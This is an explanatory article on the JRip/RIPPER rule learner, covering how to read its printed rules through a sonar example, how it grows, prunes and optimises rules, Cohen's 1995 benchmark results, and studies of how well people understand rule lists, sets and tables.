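# Rule learners such as JRip as models that people can inspect and correct

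## What a learned rule set is and how to read one

A rule learner is a machine-learning program that takes past cases with known outcomes and produces a list of if-then rules for deciding new cases. The lists are often short, and a person who knows the subject can read one through, object to a rule and rewrite it, which is hard or impossible with most other machine-learning models. A standard example is JRip, which implements the RIPPER algorithm in Weka, a free toolkit from the University of Waikato in New Zealand. It is still unclear whether people understand and correct such rules as well as designers hope, and how much accuracy the rules lose compared with larger models that nobody can read.

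A rule learner learns from a table. Each row is an example, which is a case together with the right answer. One column holds the class, the answer that the model has to predict, and each of the others holds an attribute, a measured or recorded property of the case. For example, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Connectionist Bench (Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks)* is a table of 208 sonar echoes, 111 from a metal cylinder (the "mine") and 97 from rocks. Each of its 60 attributes is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the echo's energy in one frequency band, and the class is M for mine or R for rock.

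A condition is a test on one attribute, such as "the energy in band 12 is at most 0.2237". A rule joins conditions with "and" and names the class to predict when all of them hold. A rule's coverage is the set of examples that satisfy all its conditions, whether or not the rule predicts their class correctly. Some examples will satisfy none of these rules, so the list ends with a default rule, which has no conditions and predicts one class for all remaining examples.

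### A complete model in three lines

An example in the documentation of mlr3extralearners, an add-on package for the statistical language R, applies JRip to the sonar table. JRip prints one line for each rule, and the top line of the model looks like this:

```
(V12 <= 0.2237) and (V20 <= 0.5224) => Class=R (38.0/3.0)
```

The whole model has only three such lines. With the symbols spelled out, they are:

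| Conditions | Predicted class | Examples covered | Examples wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V12 is at most 0.2237 and V20 is at most 0.5224 | R (rock) | 38 | 3 |
| V48 is at most 0.0755 and V31 is at least 0.4161 | R (rock) | 18 | 2 |
| none | M (mine) | 83 | 15 |

V1, V2 and so on are the names mlr3's *mlr_tasks_sonar* gives to the energies. The top line predicts a rock if the energy is at most 0.2237 in band 12 and at most 0.5224 in band 20. The next line also predicts a rock, if there is very little energy in band 48 and at least 0.4161 in band 31. The last line is the default rule, which has no conditions and predicts a mine for every other echo.

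The two numbers that JRip prints in brackets, which fill the last two columns of the table, are counts from training. JRip learned this model from 139 of the 208 echoes. The rule on bands 12 and 20 covers 38 of them and gets 3 wrong, meaning that 3 of the 38 were mines. Weka counts a rule's coverage after setting aside the examples that earlier rules cover, so the 18 beside the rule on bands 48 and 31 leaves out any echo that the line above it had already taken. That is why 38, 18 and 83 add up to exactly 139. (JRip prints the counts with decimal points because Weka allows examples to carry different weights. Here every echo counts as one.)

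A reader can calculate from the printout that the training set had 66 rock echoes and 73 mine echoes. The two rock rules catch 35 and 16 of the rock echoes, and the other 15 reach the default rule. That rule is the weakest, mislabeling 18% of the echoes that reach it and making 15 of the model's 20 training errors. It also doesn't describe what a mine sounds like. It labels an echo M only because the echo failed at least one condition in each of the rules above.

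These counts overstate the model's accuracy because JRip chose its thresholds to fit the same 139 echoes. A fairer estimate requires held-out data, which are labelled examples that the designer keeps out of training and uses only to measure accuracy. On the remaining 69 echoes, which were held out, the model got 17 wrong, an error rate of 24.6%, compared with 14.4% in training. Answering "mine" every time would have been wrong on 31 of the 69, so the two rock rules cut the error by nearly half. Fürnkranz (2012), in *Rule Learning in a Nutshell*, gives an extreme example of why training counts are unreliable. A learner could write one rule for each positive example, using all of its attribute values as conditions. That model would score 100% on its training data but miss every positive case that wasn't in that data.

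### Why order does not matter with two classes

Both sonar rules predict rocks because of how JRip handles classes. According to Weka's *Class JRip*, the program works from the least frequent class to the most frequent. As Witten (2014) explains in *More Data Mining with Weka*, it writes no rules for the most frequent class and makes that class the default. So when there are two classes, all the rules predict the rarer one.

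"Rarer" here means rarer in the training sample, and a single example can decide which class that is. Another version of the same documentation page, mlr3extralearners' *mlr learners classif.JRip*, has the same code with a different random split, which put 69 mines and 70 rocks into training. That run produced three rules for mines, with rock as the default. The two models have rules for opposite classes, but they partly agree. In both, low energy in band 12 and high energy in band 31 each count towards a rock. Their held-out errors are also almost the same (16 of 69 in the newer run). But someone who read only one printout would get a description of either rocks or mines, depending on the split.

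A two-class JRip model is a single logical statement, an "or" of "and"s, with a default. The sonar model predicts R if (V12 and V20 are both low) or (V48 is low and V31 is high), and otherwise predicts M. Since "A or B" is true in the same cases as "B or A", swapping the two rock rules changes no prediction. Witten, Frank and Hall, in *Data Mining*, make the same point about any list whose rules all predict the same class. The default must stay last because it has no conditions and so covers every case.

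Swapping the rules would still change the printed counts if any echo satisfies both. It could also change the probability that JRip can report with a class, because that probability comes from the class counts of the rule that fires. A reader can therefore treat each rock rule as a sufficient reason for predicting a rock, but "18 covered, 2 wrong" does not describe how the lower rule performs on its own, and the printout does not include that information.

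### Why order matters with three or more

Fürnkranz uses a table of 18 drivers, of whom twelve drive a mini, four a sports car and two a family car. The attributes are education, marital status, sex and whether the driver has children. JRip learns rules for the rarest class first, and doing the same here, starting with the family car, soon gives the rule "if the driver is male, married and has children, predict a family car". This rule covers both family-car drivers and nobody else.

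RIPPER deletes the examples that its finished rules cover before it turns to the next class. Among the sixteen drivers who remain, a rule that predicts a sports car for men with only primary education covers two drivers, and both own sports cars. In the full table, the rule also covers driver 4, a married man with children who drives a family car. Read from the top, the list classifies him correctly because the family rule comes before the sports rule. If the sports rule came first, the list would wrongly predict a sports car for him.

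This is a decision list, a set of rules in a fixed order where the first rule that covers a case determines the predicted class. Every rule after the first therefore has an unwritten condition that no earlier rule applies. Witten warns students that viewing such rules as independent "nuggets of knowledge" is tempting but misleading. For JRip, this warning matters most between rules for different classes. Reordering the rules within one class's group doesn't change the predicted class, as in the sonar model.

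Other learners produce a decision set, whose rules have no order. A person can read each rule alone, but two rules may predict different classes for the same case, so the model also needs a method for resolving conflicts. The choice of method can change the prediction. Driver 13 in the same table is a married man with a university education and no children. He satisfies a rule for sports cars that covers four sports-car drivers and one mini driver, and also a rule for minis that covers two mini drivers. Adding the counts gives 4 for the sports car and 3 for the mini. Averaging the proportions gives 0.4 for the sports car and 0.6 for the mini, which is what he drives. To understand a decision set's predictions, a reader therefore needs to know its method for resolving conflicts as well as its rules.

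### Where JRip comes from

In 1994 Johannes Fürnkranz and Gerhard Widmer published incremental reduced error pruning (IREP), a fast way of learning rules from data that contain errors. William Cohen of AT&T Bell Laboratories tested it on 37 benchmark problems, including the sonar table, and found it quick but often less accurate than C4.5rules, an established rule learner. Cohen's *Fast Effective Rule Induction* (1995) presented an improved version called RIPPER, for "repeated incremental pruning to produce error reduction". Xin Xu and Eibe Frank wrote the Weka version, JRip, which avoids what seemed to be two bugs in Cohen's program and so can give slightly different rules. *A Voting Approach for Explainable Classification with Rule Learning* (2023) still describes RIPPER as the state of the art in its field.

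Cohen began with reasons for wanting rules, the first being that people find rule sets relatively easy to understand. He cited one earlier work for this claim and tested no readers himself. He also said that rule learners have good accuracy compared with decision trees on many problems, and that it is easy to give them some kinds of prior knowledge. Nearly twenty years later, Witten similarly told students that people like rules and often prefer them to trees.

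Learned rule sets appeal partly because they are small. On a table of diabetes tests, Witten's slides compare a decision tree of 39 nodes with a JRip model of four rules and nine conditions, and the JRip model is slightly more accurate (76% against 74%). The procedure that produces such a small model includes an optimisation step that Witten calls "fiendishly complicated" in FutureLearn's *Generating good decision rules*. He does not explain it in detail, and people can read the rules without understanding it.

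The diabetes model's numbers are also easier to judge than the sonar model's. Its top rule predicts a positive test when plasma glucose is at least 132 and body mass index is at least 30. A doctor can judge whether those thresholds are reasonable, but hardly anyone could do the same for the sonar model's value of 0.0755 in band 48.

### Reading the model, tracing a decision, changing the model

"Easy to understand" can mean different things. A designer may want to take in the whole model, to know how it will treat cases in general. Someone may need to trace one decision, for instance because a customer has complained about it. Or the designer may want to change the model to fix a fault. The sonar model is small enough for all three purposes, but a larger model may suit some and not others.

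*FOLD-R++* (2021), which presents a competitor to RIPPER, includes for comparison a list of 53 rules about people's work, education and family status. Few readers could remember them all, but a decision is still easy to trace when a rule fires. The first rule has six conditions: a woman, never married, in private employment, working 35 to 40 hours a week, with an education level of 7 to 9 and capital gains below 9,999.9. A clerk could check these against a file in a minute. A decision is much harder to explain when no rule covers the person. The full reason is that the person failed all 53 rules, possibly at a different condition each time, whereas the corresponding reason in the sonar model takes two short clauses.

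A black-box ensemble is even harder to inspect and correct. It combines many trees or other predictors, often hundreds, by voting or by adding up their outputs. The usual example is a random forest, in which decision trees vote. A person can read any single tree, but no single tree decides a case, and editing one shifts one vote by an amount that is hard to foresee.

The common remedy is a post hoc explanation, a description of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (2018) uses Weka's JRip as that method, to learn rules that describe a trained model. The output has the same form as the sonar printout, with conditions, classes and a final "else" for the most common class. Such rules may well help someone form an idea of the whole model, or of why a particular case came out as it did.

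Rules that explain a trained model give no direct way to change it. If an expert objects to a threshold in the rules and corrects it, the model does not change and will treat the next case as it would have before. To carry the correction over, the designer has to take another step, such as altering the training examples and retraining, or adding a filter that overrides some of the model's outputs. The designer could also discard the model and use the rules in its place, but then they no longer explain anything and have to be judged on their own accuracy. The rules also only approximate the model, so the expert may have objected to something the model does not do.

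This gap does not exist when the JRip rule set is itself the model, because the rules people read are the same ones that classify each case. A few lines of code in any programming language reproduce the sonar model completely. If someone lowers the threshold on band 12 from 0.2237 to 0.2, echoes with energies between those two values in that band can no longer count as rocks under the top rule. They become mines, unless the rule on bands 48 and 31 covers them. The edit needs no retraining, and anyone can work out in advance which echoes it will affect. Testing on held-out data is the only way to find out whether it improves the model.

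## How JRip learns its rules

JRip builds a rule set one rule at a time, and each rule one condition at a time. It first makes each rule too specific, then shortens it using examples that it didn't use to grow the rule. Once a class has a full set of rules, JRip looks for a better version of each. Most of these steps are simple enough to work by hand, and they explain much of what appears in the printout, including thresholds with four decimals that no expert would have chosen.

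### Splitting the examples

JRip learns the rules for one class at a time, starting with the rarest. It treats the examples of the current class as positives and all other examples still in the table as negatives.

Before each rule, JRip shuffles the examples and splits them at random into a growing set, which it uses to write the rule, and a pruning set, which it uses to shorten it. By default, it cuts the data into three parts and uses two for growing and one for pruning, the same proportions Cohen used. It also keeps the mix of classes about the same in both sets. *Iterative Optimization of Rule Sets* (Du, 2010) explains that an unlucky split could otherwise leave the pruning set with no examples of the class that the rule predicts, which would make pruning meaningless. In an invented table of 300 positive and 1,200 negative examples, the growing set would get 200 positives and 800 negatives,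 and the pruning set would get 100 positives and 400 negatives.

The idea of two sets comes from an older method called reduced error pruning (REP). REP grew a complete rule set that fitted the growing data perfectly before it deleted any conditions or rules. Cohen had shown that on noisy data this could take time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples. Du describes another problem, which is that shortening an early rule makes it cover more examples, but REP had already learned the later rules from the examples that the longer version left over. IREP, the predecessor of RIPPER, prunes each rule immediately after growing it and makes a new split for the next one, and JRip does the same.

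### Growing a rule

A new rule has no conditions, so it covers the whole growing set. JRip then tries every condition that the data allow. If an attribute's values are categories, the condition names one of them, such as "outlook is rainy". If the values are numbers, the condition is "at most" or "at least" some value. JRip adds the condition with the highest information gain, a measure from an earlier rule learner called FOIL:

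gain = p × (log₂(p/t) − log₂(P/T))

Here the rule covers T examples, P of them positive, before the new condition is added, and t examples, p of them positive, afterwards. The difference between the logarithms measures, in bits, how much purer the covered examples have become. Multiplying by p favours conditions that keep many positives.

In the invented growing set, P is 200 and T is 1,000. Suppose two conditions, A and B, are the best candidates:

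| Condition | Positives kept | Negatives kept | Share positive | Bits per positive | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 120 | 80 | 60% | 1.58 | 190 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 92% | 2.21 | 132 |

JRip chooses A because A keeps twice as many positives as B, though B is much purer and a person writing a single rule by hand might well choose B.

JRip then searches among the 200 examples that satisfy A. Suppose condition C does best, keeping 64 positives and 4 negatives (a gain of 42), and condition D then keeps 40 positives and no negatives (a gain of 3.5). The rule "A and C and D" now makes no mistakes on the growing set, so JRip stops adding conditions. Adding D seems to do more harm than good, since it removes 24 positives to exclude 4 negatives.

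This search is greedy. JRip takes the best single step each time and does not go back to check whether starting with B would have led to a better rule. It can also miss conditions that work only as a pair. Suppose a machine fails when exactly one of its two switches is on, and all four settings are equally common. The condition "the first switch is on" keeps half of the failures and half of the other cases, so the share of failures stays the same and the gain is zero. The same is true of every other condition on a single switch, even though the rule "the first switch is on and the second is off" would select only failures.

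For numeric attributes, the learner must also choose a threshold. Du's example has five rainy days, with temperatures of 65, 68, 70, 71 and 75 degrees. People played golf at 68, 70 and 75 but not at 65 or 71. The class changes three times as the temperature rises, so Du's own version of RIPPER tests only three cut points, each in both directions. Each lies midway between two neighbouring temperatures, for example at 66.5. Cohen's program instead uses values that occur in the training data. A threshold chosen that way, such as the sonar model's 0.2237 for band 12, depends on which echoes were in the training set, so it can look more precise than it is.

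### Shortening it from the end

JRip next tests the finished rule on the pruning set. It considers deleting the last condition, the last two, and so on. Cohen's score for each version is

(p − n) / (p + n)

where p and n are the positives and negatives that the rule covers in the pruning set. Suppose "A and C and D" covers 18 positives and 2 negatives there, so that it scores 16/20, or 0.80. Without D, the rule covers 30 positives and 3 negatives and scores 27/33, or 0.82, so D goes. If deleting C as well leaves 60 positives and 40 negatives, the score falls to 0.20, and C stays. The rule that enters the rule set is "A and C".

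JRip actually calculates (p + 1)/(p + n + 2), which gives 0.86, 0.89 and 0.60 for the same three versions. According to Weka, Cohen's formula, (p − n)/(p + n), equals 2p/(p + n) − 1, so it ranks rules exactly as the plain share of positives, p/(p + n), does. The added 1 and 2 in JRip's formula give a score of 0.5 to a rule that covers nothing. A rule that covers one positive and nothing else scores 1 with Cohen's formula but only 0.67 with JRip's, well below the 0.89 for "A and C". JRip's formula therefore makes it harder for a rule to be chosen on the basis of one or two pruning examples.

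IREP used a different measure, the share of all pruning examples that the rule classifies correctly:

(p + (N − n)) / (P + N)

P and N are now the total numbers of positives and negatives in the pruning set, which are the same for every version of the rule, so only p − n affects the ranking. Cohen compared a rule that covers 2,000 positives and 1,000 negatives with one that covers 1,000 positives and one negative. Because p − n is 1,000 for the first rule and 999 for the second, IREP's measure ranks the first slightly higher, even though a third of that rule's predictions are wrong. Cohen's own measure scores the first rule 0.33 and the second 0.998.

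Cohen blamed the old measure for IREP's failure to improve with more data on some problems. In one artificial test, IREP had to learn "a and b, or a and c, or a and d and e" from error-free examples. Its error was 9.5% with both 100 and 100,000 examples. Cohen's revised program, which has a new stopping rule as well as the new measure, did converge on this problem.

The new measure may not be the main reason the revised program did better. IREP's inventors had already tried a variant, IREP2, that prunes by p/(p + n), which ranks rules in the same way as the new measure. In Cohen's tests, IREP2 had a lower error than C4.5rules on 11 problems and a higher error on 25, which is no better than IREP did. Cohen's revision differs from IREP2 mainly in the new stopping rule.

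The order of the conditions also limits what pruning can do, because JRip can only cut from the end. In an example from Du, a rule with conditions on surface quality, carbon, shape and thickness, in that order, misclassifies 7.17% of 697 examples. Dropping thickness lowers the error to 3.59%, but dropping shape as well raises it to 5.02%, so the best rule JRip can reach by cutting from the end has three conditions. Removing carbon from the middle of that rule leaves two conditions and lowers the error to 2.87%. An expert who objects to a condition in the middle of a JRip rule may therefore be right that the rule would do better without it.

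### When to stop adding rules

After adding "A and C", JRip deletes all 94 positives and 7 negatives that the rule covers across the two sets. Without this step, the next search would probably find A again. JRip then reshuffles the remaining 206 positives and 1,193 negatives, splits them and grows another rule.

Cohen's version of IREP stopped as soon as a new rule was wrong on more than half of the pruning examples it covered. Cohen found that this often ended the search too early, especially when a class needs many narrow rules. A narrow rule covers only a few pruning examples, so its estimated error is unreliable, and one bad estimate was enough to stop the program.

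Cohen's replacement is the description length. If two people have the same table but only one knows the classes, she can send the other the rules and a list of the examples they get wrong. The description length is the number of bits in this message. A long rule set takes many bits to state, and one that is too short leaves many exceptions to list, so the shortest message balances size against error. The encoding comes from *MDL and Categorical Theories (Continued)* (Quinlan, 1995). Quinlan added it to C4.5rules and found a small improvement in accuracy across 25 datasets.

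The code depends on the cost of picking out k items from a list of n when both people expect a proportion p of the list:

S(n, k, p) = k × log₂(1/p) + (n − k) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

A rule with k conditions then costs

0.5 × (‖k‖ + S(n, k, k/n))

bits, where n is the number of possible conditions and ‖k‖ is the number of bits needed to send the number k. Xu, in *Class RuleStats*, counts one possible condition for each category and two for each numeric value ("at most" and "at least"). The factor of 0.5 allows for overlap between attributes.

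Cohen's 1995 paper leaves out the formula for the exceptions, but his patent application for RIPPER, Cohen (1997), in *Rule induction on large noisy data sets*, includes it. When the rules cover no more than half of the examples, the exceptions cost

log₂(T + 1) + S(U, fn, e/2U) + S(C, fp, fp/C)

bits. C and U are the numbers of covered and uncovered examples, and T is their sum. The false positives, fp, are negatives that the rules cover, the false negatives, fn, are positives that they miss, and e is the total number of errors. (The application describes T as the number of exceptions, which must be a slip, because Du's version of the formula has the total number of examples there.) When the rules cover more than half, the last two terms become S(C, fp, e/2C) + S(U, fn, fn/U). The 2 in e/2U and e/2C reflects an expectation that half of the errors are false positives. Xu's code takes the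 expected share as an input instead.

With no rules, the message for the invented table has to list all 300 positives as exceptions, which takes about 1,190 bits by Cohen's formula. Adding the rule "A and C" reduces the exceptions to 949 bits. If the table allows 200 possible conditions, stating the rule takes 9 bits, so the total falls to 958. A next rule with three conditions that covers 3 more positives and no negatives would save about 9 bits of exceptions but take about 13 bits to state. The total would rise by about 4 bits, even though the rule makes no mistakes.

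JRip would continue past this point, because it stops adding rules only when the total is more than 64 bits above the smallest total so far. This lets the search get past a few unhelpful rules in case a better one follows. JRip then goes back through the set, starting with the last rule, and deletes any rule whose removal shortens the total. It would probably delete the three-condition rule. A real but rare pattern can therefore be missing from the printout, because stating the rule takes more bits than it saves on the few examples it covers.

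JRip also stops when no positive examples remain, or when a new rule is wrong at least half the time. Cohen's paper presents the description length as a replacement for the 50% test, but the program code in the patent application has both. JRip lets the user switch off the 50% test.

### Going back over the rules

JRip learns its rules one at a time, so a rule that was the best choice when it was learned may no longer be the best once the set is complete. RIPPER's main addition to IREP is an optimisation pass that re-evaluates each rule with the others in place.

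The pass takes the rules in the order in which JRip learned them. For each one, JRip reshuffles and splits the data again and writes two alternatives:

- The *replacement* starts from nothing, as a new rule would. For "A and C", it might begin with B this time.
- The *revision* starts from the existing rule and adds further conditions to it. "A and C" might become "A and C and E".

JRip prunes both alternatives to minimise the error of the whole rule set. It scores them by (TP + TN)/(P + N), where TP and TN are the numbers of positives and negatives that end up on the correct side. Cohen had removed this measure from the building stage, but it makes more sense here. While JRip is still building the set, an overly broad rule takes positives that a later, more accurate rule could have covered. During optimisation the later rules already exist, and Du's version first removes the pruning examples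 that they cover, so the remaining examples are a fair test of what this one rule adds to the set.

JRip then tries the original rule, the replacement and the revision in the rule set in turn. For each one, it calculates how short the total description could become if it also deleted any rules that make the description longer. It keeps the version with the shortest total. Nössig, Hell and Moser (2022) give a compact restatement of RIPPER that compares only the replacement and the revision. Cohen's and Weka's descriptions of the algorithm also include the original in the comparison, so a rule can remain unchanged after the pass.

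Some positive examples may now be uncovered, because the new version of a rule can cover fewer examples than the old one. JRip returns to the building stage to add rules for them, then again deletes any rule that increases the total description length. By default, it runs the whole pass twice. Cohen calls the two-pass version RIPPER2.

### Weka's defaults and departures from Cohen

The options page, Weka's *JRip*, lists these settings, along with a switch for debugging output:

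| Option | Meaning | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F | Number of parts in the split, one of which is for pruning | 3 |
| N | Minimum total weight of the examples in a rule | 2 |
| O | Number of optimisation passes | 2 |
| S | Seed for the random shuffling | 1 |
| E | Turns off the 50% error test | test on |
| P | Turns off pruning | pruning on |

The 64-bit margin is not among them. JRip's code fixes it as a constant.

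JRip's authors believe that the two apparent bugs they avoided in Cohen's program only slightly affected the size and accuracy of the rule sets. They compared the programs on an artificial problem and on tables from the UCI repository, and judged them similar in accuracy, size and speed. Some differences remain when several classes are equally common, because Cohen's program does not define an order for them. Du reports that JRip puts such classes in random order. The differences are clearest in a table of hearing disorders with 24 classes and only 226 examples.

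Xu copied at least one part of Cohen's program despite having doubts about it. When the program tests whether deleting a rule would shorten the description, it assumes that no later rule would cover the examples that the deleted rule had covered, instead of recounting what the later rules would cover. In the documentation, Xu calls this "quite bizzare" and questions whether the assumption is reasonable. If a later rule would have covered those examples correctly, the program overestimates how long the description would be without the deleted rule, and may keep an unnecessary rule.

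JRip also applies its minimum of two examples per rule in a way that a user might not expect. Du found that JRip picks the condition with the highest gain before checking how many examples it covers. If it covers too few, JRip ends the search instead of trying the next-best condition. Du's version excludes such conditions in advance and usually learns more rules than JRip.

### How RIPPER did in 1995

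Cohen tested each stage of the work against C4.5rules on the 37 benchmark problems. In the table below, a win is a problem on which the program had a lower error than C4.5rules. An error ratio of 1.13 means that the program's errors were on average 13% higher than those of C4.5rules. The ratios leave out the mushroom classification problem, where error rates were so close to zero that the ratios reached 17.5.

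| Program | What it adds | Wins | Losses | Ties | Error ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IREP | | 11 | 23 | 3 | 1.13 |
| IREP* | New pruning measure and stopping rule | 16 | 21 | 0 | 1.06 |
| RIPPER | One optimisation pass | 20 | 15 | 2 | 1.01 |
| RIPPER2 | A second pass | 21 | 15 | 1 | 0.99 |

The improvements over IREP are well supported. IREP* beat IREP on 28 problems and lost on 8, and RIPPER beat IREP* on 28 and lost on 7. The second pass added much less than the first. RIPPER2's lead over C4.5rules was not statistically significant, and Cohen called the program only "very competitive".

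Many of the 37 problems were also related. Ten were versions of one text-sorting task, five concerned the same table of bridges, and five more came from two other families. Counting each family once leaves 21 separate problems and an error ratio of 1.01, so the fairest reading is that RIPPER2 and C4.5rules were about equally accurate. RIPPER2's errors were about 6% lower than those of C4.5rules on tables of more than 150 examples and 5% higher on smaller ones. None of these comparisons involved a black-box ensemble.

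RIPPER2's clearer advantage over C4.5rules was speed. Cohen generated up to 500,000 examples of an artificial problem and gave 20% of them noisy labels. RIPPER2 processed the full set in 61 minutes of computing time on 1995 hardware, and its running time grew almost in proportion to the number of examples. The running time of C4.5rules grew roughly with the cube of that number, and Cohen estimated that it would have needed 79 years for the full set. C4.5rules starts with the rules from an unpruned decision tree, then deletes or adds rules one at a time. On noisy data, the number of starting rules grows as examples are added, whereas RIPPER starts with a rule set that is already about the right size.

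Rule learning can still be slow on large tables. Nössig and colleagues used a Python version of RIPPER on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 black-or-white pixels. They first grouped similar images to break the task into smaller problems, and the work then took just under two hours. Their own version of FOIL, a simpler rule learner that does no pruning, took only a few minutes.

### What to keep in mind when reading the rules

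An attribute that is missing from a JRip model may still be closely related to the class. If echoes with low energy in band 12 of the sonar table also tend to have low energy in band 11, adding a test on band 11 to a rule that already tests band 12 barely improves it. JRip will leave band 11 out, although it might have been nearly as good as band 12 on its own. The printed rules contain conditions that were enough for the task, so an expert who expected a different attribute has not necessarily found a mistake.

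Readers can learn something from the order of conditions within a rule. JRip adds the condition with the highest gain first, and because gain favours conditions that keep many positives, the first condition is often broad and not very accurate by itself. Later conditions narrow the rule. The last ones came closest to being pruned, and on a small table the decision to keep them may have rested on very few examples. In the sonar model, the pruning set for the first rule had only about 46 echoes, about 22 of them rocks.

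JRip's default seed is 1, so running it again on the same table gives the same rules. This can make a model look more stable than it is, because a different seed changes every split, which may change the conditions and thresholds in the printout.

Missing values can lead the model to predict the common class. In Cohen's program, a condition fails whenever the case has no value for that attribute. Cohen chose this so that the learner would look for positives using tests known to succeed. A patient without a glucose reading therefore can't satisfy the top rule of the diabetes model, which requires a glucose level of at least 132. Unless another rule covers her, the default rule predicts a negative test, as it would if her measured glucose were low.

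## How size, order and layout affect what people understand

JRip sets the length of a rule set using description length, a count of bits that doesn't measure how easily people understand the rules. A short description length makes the rules less likely to fit noise in the training data, but people may still misread them. To find out how well people understand a model, researchers have to give them tasks to do with it.

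### Measuring understanding by performance

In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) define one model as more comprehensible than another, for a given task, if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. A mistake here means giving a different answer from the model's, so someone who follows the sonar rules exactly makes none, even on the 17 held-out echoes that the rules misclassify.

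A model that predicts "mine" for every echo would get a perfect score for comprehensibility, since it has no conditions to misapply. Comparing comprehensibility is therefore useful only between models that do roughly the same job.

The choice of task also makes a large difference. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people about decision trees that sort animals into classes such as mammal, bird and fish. A tree tests one attribute at each branching point, and each path ends in a leaf that names a class, so a path works like a rule. The respondents were researchers, university staff and students in computing, and 52 completed all the tasks.

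| Task | What the person had to do | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classify | Find the class that the tree gives to an animal | 97.6% |
| Validate | Decide whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% |
| Explain | Say which of an animal's attributes would have to change to put it in another class | 87.7% |
| Discover | Find the property that makes a few members of a class unusual, such as birds that don't fly | 72.8% |

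Almost everyone could use the trees to classify, but when people had to discover something new from them, over a quarter of the answers were wrong. The discover questions used different trees, which accounts for some of the difference. Experience helped most on the discover task, where people with a doctorate in data mining got 89% right and students got 64%. The definition from Fürnkranz and colleagues is closest to the classify task, but an expert's search for a fault in a model is more like the explain and discover tasks.

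Most experiments also record how long people take. When the instructions stress accuracy, people tend to slow down on a difficult model, so the difficulty may not appear in the error rate.

### What the usual counts leave out

Researchers can't run an experiment on every model that a learner produces, so they usually count things instead. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, count the rules, the conditions in each rule and the overlap, meaning the examples that satisfy two rules at once. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) also lists the number of different attributes and the number of values that each condition can take. Here are the main counts for the sonar model:

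| Count | Sonar model | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | 2, plus the default | How long each rule is |
| Conditions per rule | 2 | Whether earlier rules also have to fail |
| Total conditions | 4 | How many of them a reader must check for one case |
| Different attributes | 4 | Whether the reader knows what they mean |
| Overlap | Not in the printout | Whether the overlapping rules predict different classes |

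Overlap between rules matters most in a decision set, where the rules have no order. Lakkaraju and colleagues' system applies the rule with the best training score when a case satisfies several, and assigns the most common class when a case satisfies none. It classified between 14% and 22% of cases in one of these two ways, depending on the dataset.

### Why the fourth rule depends on the first three

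Lakkaraju and colleagues show a decision list for diagnosing patients that begins like this:

1. If the patient has a respiratory illness, smokes and is at least 50, predict lung cancer.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is at risk of depression, predict depression.
3. Otherwise, if the patient's body mass index is at least 0.2 and the patient is at least 60, predict diabetes.
4. Otherwise, if the patient has headaches and dizziness, predict depression.

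Two more rules and a default follow. Rule 4 lists only two conditions, headaches and dizziness, but it applies only if the patient does not satisfy any of rules 1 to 3. Written out in full, it therefore has eight conditions, six of which come from the earlier rules. For example, a 65-year-old non-smoker with headaches and dizziness, no known risk of depression and a body mass index above the threshold meets both of rule 4's listed conditions, but the list predicts diabetes because rule 3 also applies and comes first.

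Readers can sometimes find the answer without checking every condition. If the patient is under 50, age alone excludes rules 1 and 3. Rules 2 and 4 both predict depression, so the answer is depression whether or not rule 2 applies. A practised reader may notice such shortcuts, but the usual counts don't show which cases have them.

The hidden "nots" in a decision list are probably a large part of the difficulty. When Piltaver and colleagues asked participants to check statements against a tree, people took longer and made more mistakes on negated statements than on positive ones. Negation had a bigger effect than adding leaves or branches. Participants in that experiment could see the "not", but readers of a decision list have to supply it themselves.

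Lakkaraju and colleagues also learned a decision set from the same medical data. It has seven rules with 18 conditions. The list looks simpler by that count, with six rules, a default and only 10 conditions. They then tested people on sets and lists from their experiments. On multiple-choice questions about the boundaries between a model's classes, people were 17% more accurate and 22% faster with a set than with a list. When they described a class in writing, they were three times as accurate with a set, and used 74% fewer words and 71% less time.

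The descriptions also show that most people treated a class as a collection of alternative conditions in no particular order, whichever kind of model they were shown. This is correct for a rule set but wrong for a rule list, and Witten warns students about this mistake.

Some of the advantage may come from size. The new learner produced up to 62% fewer rules than the list learners it was compared with, and its rules were up to 63% shorter. The participants worked with models from those same experiments. But size wouldn't explain why people left the order out of their descriptions, so that result is the better evidence against lists. Both tasks also concerned whole classes rather than individual cases. A person tracing one patient through a list can start at the top and stop at the first rule that applies.

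Ignoring the order of JRip's rules can lead to wrong predictions only when there are three or more classes. Even then, JRip's lists are somewhat easier to follow than the medical one, which goes from depression to diabetes and back to depression. JRip lists all the rules for one class before starting the next, so a reader only has to check that the rules for earlier classes don't match.

### Tables, trees and printed rules

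*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared four formats: decision tables, trees with two-way splits, rules like JRip's, and "oblique" rules, whose conditions test a weighted sum of several attributes. In credit-scoring tasks, business students who had never used any of the formats classified cases, checked statements against a model and decided whether two models were equivalent. The students were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with the other formats, and voted them the easiest to use.

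A decision table of this kind gives each case exactly one row. The sonar model looks like this as a table:

| V12 at most 0.2237 | V20 at most 0.5224 | V48 at most 0.0755 | V31 at least 0.4161 | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | any | any | rock |
| yes | no | yes | yes | rock |
| yes | no | yes | no | mine |
| yes | no | no | any | mine |
| no | any | yes | yes | rock |
| no | any | yes | no | mine |
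| no | any | no | any | mine |

The rows can go in any order, and no case can match two of them. The four "mine" rows also state when the model predicts a mine, which the default rule in the printout doesn't. But the table is longer, with seven rows instead of three lines, and each further yes-or-no condition can double the number of combinations. The diabetes model's nine conditions allow up to 512 combinations before anyone merges rows. A designer who wants to use the result from Huysmans and colleagues should first check that the model's table would be a manageable size.

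It is also unclear how far the result applies to people who work with rules regularly. Piltaver and colleagues found large differences between experts and students on the harder tasks, and warn that surveys of students alone could be biased. The best format may also depend on the question. *Visualizing Rule Sets* describes another comparison, in which structured if-then-else text beat both trees and tables when people had to find the conditions that lead to a particular action. That makes sense, because a table is convenient for finding the class of a given case, while JRip's printout groups the conditions by class, which helps people find the conditions for a given class.

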